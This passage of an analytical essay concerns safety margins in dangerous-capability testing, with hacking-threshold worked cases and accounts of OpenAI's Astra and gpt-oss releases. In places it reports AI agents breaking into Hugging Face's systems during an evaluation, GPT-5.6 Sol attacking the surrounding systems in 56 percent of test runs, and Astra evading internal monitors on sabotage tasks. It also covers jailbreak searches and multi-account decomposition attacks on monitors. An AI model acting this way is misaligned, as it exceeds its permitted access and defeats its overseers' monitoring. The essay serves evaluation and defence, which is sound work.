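where b is the number of points that ten times more training compute adds on the dangerous task. A tenfold gain is worth 30 points if b is 30, but only 5 points if b is 5. An evaluator with enough data to estimate b could probably forecast the score directly. Lifland and colleagues came to a similar view and suggested that later work should mostly follow raw performance.

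### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR reported an experiment comparing a developer's later training with modest outside effort. METR gave agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its performance had levelled off.

| Agent | Success rate |
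|---|---|
| GPT-4 after pretraining only, in a simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 as OpenAI released it in June 2023, in a simple scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| The June 2023 version in METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's later training, which changed the weights, added about 25 points, comparable to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR added 8 points, even with better prompts, more tools and a model trained to choose among eight possible actions at every step.

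The 8-point gain was not statistically significant. If the two margins of error were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. A safety margin should allow for the upper part of that range, since the experiment did not show that the gain was zero.

METR says its estimates might be too high or too low. It chose some tasks because a similar agent could sometimes do them, which may have exaggerated the differences. But it left out many obvious methods and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's own service. Only two of the tasks involved hacking, and both were very easy.

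The experiment also provides little evidence about search with a good verifier. METR's tasks did not let an agent submit several answers and learn which were right, so the experiment could not use methods such as Reflexion and LATS. An evaluator could reasonably expect a gain of about 8 points from more work on prompts and tools, but a larger gain where attackers can check their attempts.

### A forecast of later gains

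In work for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, Lifland and colleagues tried to estimate how quickly such gains accumulate. They did this because other people can keep improving an open-weight or stolen model. They listed enhancements by date, scaled down gains that seemed specific to one kind of task, and combined the rest.

Multiplying all the gains together would overstate the total because enhancements overlap. A model that can already browse the web, for example, gains less from a search engine. Lifland and colleagues sorted the gains of the five kinds from largest to smallest, C₀ to C₄, and gave each smaller one less weight:

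total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴).

The constant M describes how well enhancements combine. With gains of 20 and 10, the total is 200 if M is 1, about 80 if M is 0.6, and 20 if M is 0.

The total grew about tenfold per year with M at 0.6, fourfold with M at 0.3 and fortyfold with M at 0.8. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6 largely by judgement and asked readers not to take the result too seriously. They were surprised that LATS and ReAct seemed to combine almost fully on HotpotQA, because they had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant.

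Tenfold may be too high for a frozen model. The list includes fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. Newer methods also tend to use more computing, which accounts for some of the trend. Eli Lifland later estimated all software progress at about 6.3 times per year, and that figure includes better ways of training new models, which don't improve an existing one. But the forecast leaves out methods whose gains nobody could quantify.

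There is probably also a limit to how much methods found after release can improve a given model. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any enhancement could make GPT-2, a model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. The University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a similar limit for agents that rewrite their own code. These agents improve for a while, then level off at a point that depends on how good the system is and how well it measures improvement. If so, a better verifier could allow further gains from a model that seemed to have reached its limit.

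### Retests of unchanged models

The most direct evidence comes from retesting the same model with newer methods, but few researchers do this. Aaron Scher explains in a forum comment that developers replace a flagship model within months and the tasks people care about change every couple of years. By the time a better method appears, researchers usually have a better model to use it on.

ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, is an exception because outsiders compete to build systems around existing models. In its first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). The example pairs serve as a verifier, since a searcher can check whether a proposed rule reproduces them.

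The programmer Jeremy Berman has twice set records with evolutionary search. In December 2024, he had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write up to 500 Python programs per puzzle, using the best ones as starting points for more. According to ARC Prize (2024), the organisation that runs the tests, this raised the model's score from 14 to 53.6 percent.

In the second version, described in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman replaced the programs with instructions in plain English. Grok 4 wrote 30 sets of instructions, and copies of the model scored each set by following it on the example grids. If none was perfect, the system revised the best five separately, then combined their ideas into five new sets. The scores for Grok 4 without search come from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*.

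Two companies, Poetiq and Imbue, have published similar results. Chollet and colleagues verified a system that Poetiq, a start-up, built around Gemini 3 Pro. Imbue (2026) ran one evolutionary search around several models. Poetiq also tested models on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, and The Daily Pac (2026) reposted the results. The table's last column shows the share of the original failures that the method turned into successes.

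| Model and date of the retest | Test | Before | After | Cost per task | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 14% | 54% | About $29 | 46% |
| Grok 4, September 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | 68% | 80% | $8.42, up from about $1 | 36% |
| Grok 4, September 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 16% | 29% | About $30, up from $2 to $4 | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% | $31, up from $0.81 | 33% |
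| Kimi K2.5, February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 12% | 34% | $2.67 | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 34% | 61% | $2.42 | 42% |
| Kimi K2.6, May 2026 | LiveCodeBench Pro | 50% | 80% | – | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, May 2026 | LiveCodeBench Pro | 79% | 91% | – | 57% |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | LiveCodeBench Pro | 90% | 94% | – | 41% |

On the programming problems, the weakest model gained 30 points and the strongest, GPT-5.5, gained 4. GPT-5.5 had few failures left to remove, and the three models' gains are much closer when measured as the share of failures removed. An evaluator who added a weak model's gain in points to a strong model's score could predict a score above 100 percent.

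Poetiq tuned its programming system using only Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the system improved every other model the company tested. An attacker may therefore be able to apply a method to a model its inventor never tried it on. For the hacking agent that Wei and colleagues studied, the best frozen-model method removed about 55 percent of failures, which is in the same range as the models in the table.

The price of such gains can fall quickly. Poetiq's system raised the cost per puzzle almost fortyfold, to $31. A few months later, Imbue got a slightly larger gain in points for $2.42 per puzzle, although with a different model. So a method that is too expensive for the reference attacker at release may become affordable before the next test.

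These results probably overstate the typical gain, because people rarely publish a method that failed. The results also come from tasks with good verifiers. Chollet and colleagues note that the systems they had seen were specific to one kind of task, and that the underlying model still needs enough knowledge of the subject.

### Separating the method from the newer model

Berman's record on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 54 percent in 2024 to 80 percent in 2025. The scores without search show that better search does not explain the rise.

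| | Without search | With Berman's search | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | 14% | 54% | 40 points |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 68% | 80% | 12 points |
| Difference | 54 points | 26 points | |

Grok 4 alone did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search, and search added much less to Grok 4's score. A margin for Claude 3.5 Sonnet should cover the 40 points it gained from search but not Grok 4's improvement, because Grok 4 would get its own test. Berman's method also changed between the two records, so the table can't show exactly how much of the difference came from the model.

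A cleaner comparison keeps the method fixed. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that writes a program to simulate an unfamiliar game, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. Switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the system's score on 25 games from 41 to 58 percent.

Poetiq's headline scores combine the effects of several changes. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq's record on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 54 percent with Gemini 3 Pro to 75 percent with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. But Poetiq had also changed its prompts and code, and the second score came from a public set of puzzles. Newer models may also be more familiar with the test. Chollet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 used ARC's colour codes without being given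 them, which suggests that its training data included many ARC puzzles.

### When the first test was poor

The largest gains are on ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 version in which a model plays simple games without knowing the rules. The score depends on how many levels the model finishes and how many actions it takes compared with a person. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the standard scaffold, which deliberately has no tools or special features.

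OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes part of the low score to the standard scaffold, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, the score rose to 38.3 percent and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

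The same model reached 85.1 percent in the scaffold described in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026). In this scaffold, the model acts by writing Python code and can save useful functions and notes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the cost as $332 for all 25 games, or about $13 each.

In August, NVIDIA reported scoring 100 percent with Claude Opus 5, which had scored about 30 percent in ARC Prize's own test. NVIDIA warns that the two tests used different settings, so the difference doesn't measure how much its system added. Strands Agents reports 99.95 percent for Opus 5 in a general-purpose scaffold, so the model probably didn't need an especially elaborate one.

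These scores need some caution because, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes, the 25 public games are an easier demonstration set and outside teams report their own scores. A new scaffold may also add very little. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) notes that a general scaffold called OpenClaw reached only 5.2 percent with Claude Opus 4.7. According to the leaderboard, that run cost $2,912, almost nine times as much as the run that scored 85.1 percent.

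Even so, a gain of about 70 points on an unchanged model would exceed any reasonable safety margin. But much of this gain was available on the day of the first test, because the two settings that OpenAI changed were already in use in its own products. Evaluators should capture gains like these by eliciting the model's abilities properly, and keep the margin for methods they couldn't have used.

### Working out a margin

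Suppose a threshold is a 50 percent success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and evaluators will retest the model in six months.

- The model succeeds 27 percent of the time with the best methods that the reference attacker can use today.
- The sampling error of the test is 6 points either way.
- The evaluators expect 10 points from better scaffolds, 5 from better ways of rewriting prompts and 5 from cheaper tokens.
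- Their estimate of the total gain could be wrong by 8 points either way.

If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(6² + 8²) = 10 points. The evaluators therefore treat the threshold as reached when

measured score + expected gain + 10 ≥ 50.

The expected gain depends on how much the three improvements overlap. Because points rise with the logarithm of the compute-equivalent gain on the straight-line assumption, the formula that Lifland and colleagues used becomes a sum:

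expected gain = 10 + M × 5 + M² × 5.

| How the improvements combine | Expected gain | Score at which the threshold counts as reached | Model at 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add up fully (M = 1) | 20 points | 20% | Reached |
| They overlap partly (M = 0.6) | 14.8 points | 25.2% | Reached |
| Only the largest matters (M = 0) | 10 points | 30% | Not reached |

The same measured score can therefore lead to different decisions, depending on a number nobody has measured well. Evaluators could narrow the range by testing today's methods separately and together. If two methods add 8 and 6 points separately but only 10 together, their gains overlap, and gains from similar future methods may too.

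The 10 points for error reflect how much risk the developer will accept. If both errors are 90 percent ranges, a model just below the line has about a 5 percent chance of passing the real threshold before the next test. A developer willing to accept even odds could drop the 10 points, which would raise the line from 25.2 to 35.2 percent in the middle case.

The published forecast provides a rough check. Tenfold growth per year is about 3.2-fold growth in six months. If ten times more training compute adds 30 points on these tasks, six months of growth is worth 15 points, close to the middle case. The range of fourfold to fortyfold growth per year gives 9 to 24 points. If ten times more compute added only 10 points, the central estimate would fall to 5 points.

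A developer can also build the margin into the test by lowering the pass mark. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10 percent of the time and met the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. The low pass mark also partly allows for repeated attempts, since a model with a 10 percent chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts.

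### Too wide a margin, or none

A margin that covered the largest jumps on record would classify almost every model as dangerous. LATS raised GPT-3.5's best score on HumanEval from 68 percent, reached with Reflexion, to 87 percent, removing 59 percent of the remaining failures. If evaluators assumed that the next method would do the same on the hacking tasks, even a model that failed every time would be credited with a score of 59 percent and exceed the threshold. Legitimate users would then face restrictions on models that could do no serious harm.

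Large jumps are also hard to predict. Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer partly because it couldn't forecast such gains with confidence. A developer might reasonably prefer its own measurements to a number that is mostly guesswork.

But leaving no margin is also a forecast, because it assumes that nobody will find a better method, or make an existing one cheaper, before the next test. That forecast is a poor one, since unchanged models often gained 10 points or more in the retests, although the published cases may be unusually successful. A developer with no margin would treat a model at 49 percent as safely below a 50 percent threshold, even though a one-point gain would be enough to reach it.

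The size of the margin should therefore depend on the task. A margin of 20 or 30 points is more defensible where attackers can easily check their attempts and try again, as with software they can copy. METR's result supports a smaller margin for tasks without such feedback, perhaps 10 to 15 points including error. The margin doesn't need to cover methods that would exceed the reference attacker's budget even after likely price cuts.

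Testing more often reduces the need for guesswork. If the evaluators in the example tested every three months and gains arrived steadily, the expected gain in the middle case would fall from 14.8 to 7.4 points. The line would rise to 32.6 percent, and the model at 27 percent would no longer count as reaching the threshold. The evaluators would have to run twice as many tests, but they could also use each one to check their last forecast.

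For an open-weight model, the margin has to cover the whole period in which people are likely to use the model, because the developer can't withdraw it after a later test. Extending the forecast for two years at 30 points per year would add 60 points and put every model over the threshold. But there is probably a limit to how much later methods can raise a weak model's score, and the developer would need to estimate that limit for the particular task. Retesting older open-weight models with current methods would be a good start.

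## Acting on the result before and after release

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct a mistaken decision to release it. The developer can limit how many requests a customer sends, look for use that resembles a search for something harmful, add safeguards, or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that developers lose these options permanently once they publish the weights. The same test result can therefore justify offering a model through the developer's servers while withholding its weights.

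Open weights also have benefits. Users can run the model privately, adapt it to their work and rely on it for years, because nobody can change or retire it. The developer can't offer these benefits and also keep the power to withdraw the model. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one safeguard that stays with the weights. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but that fine-tuning might undo it.

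Someone who steals a closed model's weights has the same freedom as someone who downloads an open-weight model. Fewer people may get the stolen copy, but they are likely to be skilled and well funded, so the developer should judge the consequences of theft by the test results at large budgets. Whether to host a dangerous model therefore depends partly on how well the developer protects its weights.

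### One model, three decisions

Suppose a threshold is a 50 percent success rate on hacking tasks where the attacker has a private copy of the target and can reset it. A model succeeds on 20 percent of single attempts, so it falls below the threshold in ordinary testing. Each attempt costs $85, about the price of one of AISI's long runs with Claude Opus 4.6. If attempts are independent, four of them succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent, and cost $340. The reference attacker has $5,000 and can write a short script, so the model reaches the threshold.

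In a hosted release, the developer adds safeguards that block 90 percent of attempts. A fifth of the remaining 10 percent succeed, so each attempt now has a 2 percent chance of success.

| Protection | What the attacker does | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Makes 4 attempts | 59% |
| Safeguards block 90% of attempts | Makes 4 attempts | 8% |
| Safeguards block 90% of attempts | Spends $5,000 on 58 attempts | 69% |
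| The developer also closes an account after 3 blocked attempts | Uses one account | 6% |
| The developer also closes an account after 3 blocked attempts | Uses ten accounts that the developer can't link | 48% |

Safeguards that block 90 percent of attempts do little against someone who can keep trying. Closing an account after its third blocked attempt limits that repetition. An attacker with one account can then search only until the first success or the third block, so the chance of success is 1 − (0.90/0.92)³, or 6 percent. The developer can therefore reasonably offer the model to the public if new accounts are hard to get and tests confirm the 90 percent figure. If the safeguards blocked only half of attempts, an attacker with one account would succeed 42 percent of the time.

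A limit on volume would add little here, since four long attempts look like ordinary work by a coding agent. It would help more against a search that needed thousands of short attempts.

The 90 percent figure is close to one OpenAI has measured. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of prompts designed to get harmful help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That test covered only the model's own refusals, not OpenAI's additional safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a test in which the attacker gets n attempts and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. Developers that count search when they measure a dangerous ability should also test their safeguards this way.

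**Restricted release.** The developer can instead give the model's full hacking ability to a few vetted organisations that defend software. This is the better choice if the developer can't link accounts, or if its safeguards would also block the defenders' work. This approach relies on those organisations to keep their access secure. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing control of an account to an attacker, the chance of at least one loss that year is about 5 percent with 50 organisations and 63 percent with 1,000. The developer should therefore start with a small group and keep monitoring it.

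**Open weights.** In this case the developer should withhold the weights. Once they were released, attackers could remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model and search for as long as they liked, and the developer would have no accounts to close. The search might also become much cheaper. AISI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19 per run, and at that price four attempts would cost less than $5. The margin would also have to cover all later use of the model.

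Withholding a new model would protect few people if an existing open-weight model did about as well with the same search. The protection may also be temporary. AISI found that the best open-weight models it tested matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If another company is likely to publish an equally capable model in six months, withholding this one gains about six months. Defenders can use that time to find and fix software flaws, so a delay followed by open release may be reasonable when the risk is hacking. It would be harder to justify for biological weapons, where defences take much longer to build.

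### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI faced a choice of this kind in August 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and several days of internal tests that showed large advances in hacking and long programming tasks. OpenAI announced the conclusion the next day, August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which contained no scores.

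OpenAI acted before it had a firm answer. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and let other work continue under stricter controls. It also strengthened encryption and other protections for the weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Its framework is stricter for a Critical model, requiring OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

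A second event influenced the response. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking evaluation that did not involve Astra. On August 18, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored. Because of the break-in, it is hard to say how much of the delay came from the test results.

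By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Part of the evidence came from a test on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both with strong protections. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official release. Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

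In these tests Astra could direct up to 64 other agents, so OpenAI counted a large amount of work around a frozen model when it applied its threshold. The results don't show how much the other agents contributed. The ban on expert suggestions makes it easier to credit the model with the attacks.

Some outside evidence was less clear. Irregular saw successful attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases but none on fully hardened targets. Since the threshold refers to hardened targets, the decision depended partly on what counts as hardened. OpenAI could have used that uncertainty to place Astra below the threshold, but it chose the more cautious reading.

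OpenAI released Astra to the public on September 3, 27 days after first announcing it, but limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a demonstration attack for a software flaw under the ordinary safeguards, and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI had in effect chosen hosted release for most uses of the same model and restricted release for the most dangerous ones.

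The case for releasing the model rests on its safeguards. Four private companies looked for prompts that would work across many harmful requests without making the model much less capable, and found none. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new ways to get help with attacks, and OpenAI then addressed them. One part of that effort used an estimated 200,000 hours on AI chips, far more than the attacker in the worked case could afford. OpenAI's testers also had the advantage of seeing the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules.

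But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When told to avoid detection, Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. This matters most if the model itself acts against its instructions, but it also weakens any safeguard that depends on reading the model's reasoning. Outsiders can't fully judge whether 27 days was enough, because OpenAI published only a summary of its report on the safeguards.

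### Testing gpt-oss before open release

A year earlier, OpenAI had to decide whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the ability to train such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained separate versions on biology, with a web browser, and on 264 hacking exercises.

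The biology version beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of the company's own biology tests, by one point. On hacking, no version did better than o3, and none of the models could solve any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High either. The company then published the weights.

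These results mostly measure gains from fine-tuning rather than from search around a frozen model. Testing fine-tuning was still the right approach, because anyone who downloads the weights can use both fine-tuning and search. Wallace and colleagues tested search only briefly. Voting among many answers to biology questions didn't help, and having the model choose among several possible next steps in a hacking exercise helped only a little.

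Repeated attempts looked more promising. From a fitted curve, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75 percent of professional-level hacking exercises. They thought a well-resourced attacker might make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but that the number would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. How serious this is depends on the price, since 367 attempts cost about $37 at 10 cents each and $3,670 at $10 each. The estimate may also be wrong because the curve was fitted to far fewer attempts, and they acknowledge that more elaborate scaffolds could have improved the results.

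METR (2025) reviewed the methods before release and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine of them. One was to show how performance changed when the model was given more computing power during use, in both biology and hacking. METR says OpenAI did this for one evaluation. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

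The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. This omission is serious for an open release because anyone can then build on a model that one company paid heavily to improve. A search that failed around gpt-oss might succeed around the retrained model.

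METR also asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Readers can see that gpt-oss generally scored below o3, but not how much higher it would have had to score for OpenAI to stop the release.

### When to test again

Because methods, prices and tools change after release, the developer should list in advance the changes that would make it test the model again.

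| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes a better search method | Try it on harmless tasks similar to the dangerous ones |
| The price of running the model falls | Recalculate success rates from the existing cost curve |
| The model gains a new tool or becomes part of a new product | Repeat the test with the new tool or product |
| Someone causes harm with the model, or nearly does | Recreate what happened in a secure environment |
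| Three or six months pass | Run the full test with current methods |

New search methods appear too often for a developer to run a full test on each one, but it can first check them quickly on harmless tasks similar to the dangerous ones. If the developer has left a 15-point margin, a method that adds 3 points on the harmless tasks can wait for the next scheduled test. If a method adds 20 points, the developer should test it on the dangerous tasks immediately.

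The developer can calculate a price trigger on the day of release. Suppose the reference attacker in the worked case had only $100. At $85 per attempt, the attacker could afford one attempt and would have a 20 percent chance of success. Three attempts would raise the chance to 49 percent and four to 59 percent, so the attacker would reach the threshold once the price fell to $25 per attempt. Anyone who follows token prices could notice when this happened.

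A new product can be a reason to retest a model even if its weights stay the same. On September 29, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", agents built on Astra that run all the time. An agent like this could keep a long search going without anyone restarting it, which is a good reason to repeat tests that had a time limit.

Incidents can also show what earlier tests missed. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test that gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. The break-in involved agents exceeding their instructions, but the same approach would work if criminals used a search program around a model. The developer could rebuild the program, run it on a safe copy of the target and find out whether other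 attackers could do the same.

A retest should also have a deadline for action. When OpenAI's internal monitors raise their most serious alarm, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A developer could apply a similar rule with a longer deadline to released models, for example by restricting a dangerous function if it can't show within a week that the model is below the threshold. With open weights, the developer can only warn defenders and apply what it has learned to the next release.

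### Who should watch, and what they can miss

The developer of a hosted model is best placed to notice misuse, because it can see the requests. But it also has a commercial reason not to look for bad news, so outsiders should be able to trigger a retest too. They can follow new methods and prices without special access. For open-weight models, nobody sees all the requests, so regular testing by public bodies matters more.

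AISI already does some of this work. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's report on the Zero Energy range, appeared about three months after GPT-6 Astra was released. Constantin reports that after the results came out, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. Tests after release can therefore help defenders even if the developer changes nothing.

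Monitoring works best when a single request is clearly harmful, but a search may consist of requests that each look harmless. The verifier usually runs on the user's computer, so the developer may see repeated requests for a slightly better program without seeing what the program is for. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine permitted steps across several sessions, accounts and products. For users outside its trusted programme, OpenAI blocks large-scale automated searches for software flaws, and repeated attempts can lead to an account review.

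To recognise a search that someone has split up, the developer has to work out which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) describes how a developer that links too few requests misses the attack, while linking unrelated ones can make innocent users' combined requests look dangerous. Some requests are also technically hard to link. OpenAI's monitor for agents that exceed their instructions can't connect requests that arrive without a lasting conversation identifier, so it checks each one separately.

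Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because harmful searches are rare. Suppose 100 of a million customers are running harmful searches. A monitor that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people. Blocking everyone flagged would be unfair to many security researchers, whose work looks most like an attack. Human reviewers could separate the attackers from the innocent, but they would need time and access to private conversations.

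A developer can measure this weakness by hiring testers to split a harmless search across several accounts and checking how much of the search the monitors link together. If the monitors usually miss the connection, the developer should assume that attackers can use many accounts. In the worked case, ten accounts raise the chance of success from 6 to 48 percent, and a few more would raise it past the threshold. The developer should then limit the dangerous ability to vetted users, even if its safeguards stop nine out of ten attempts.
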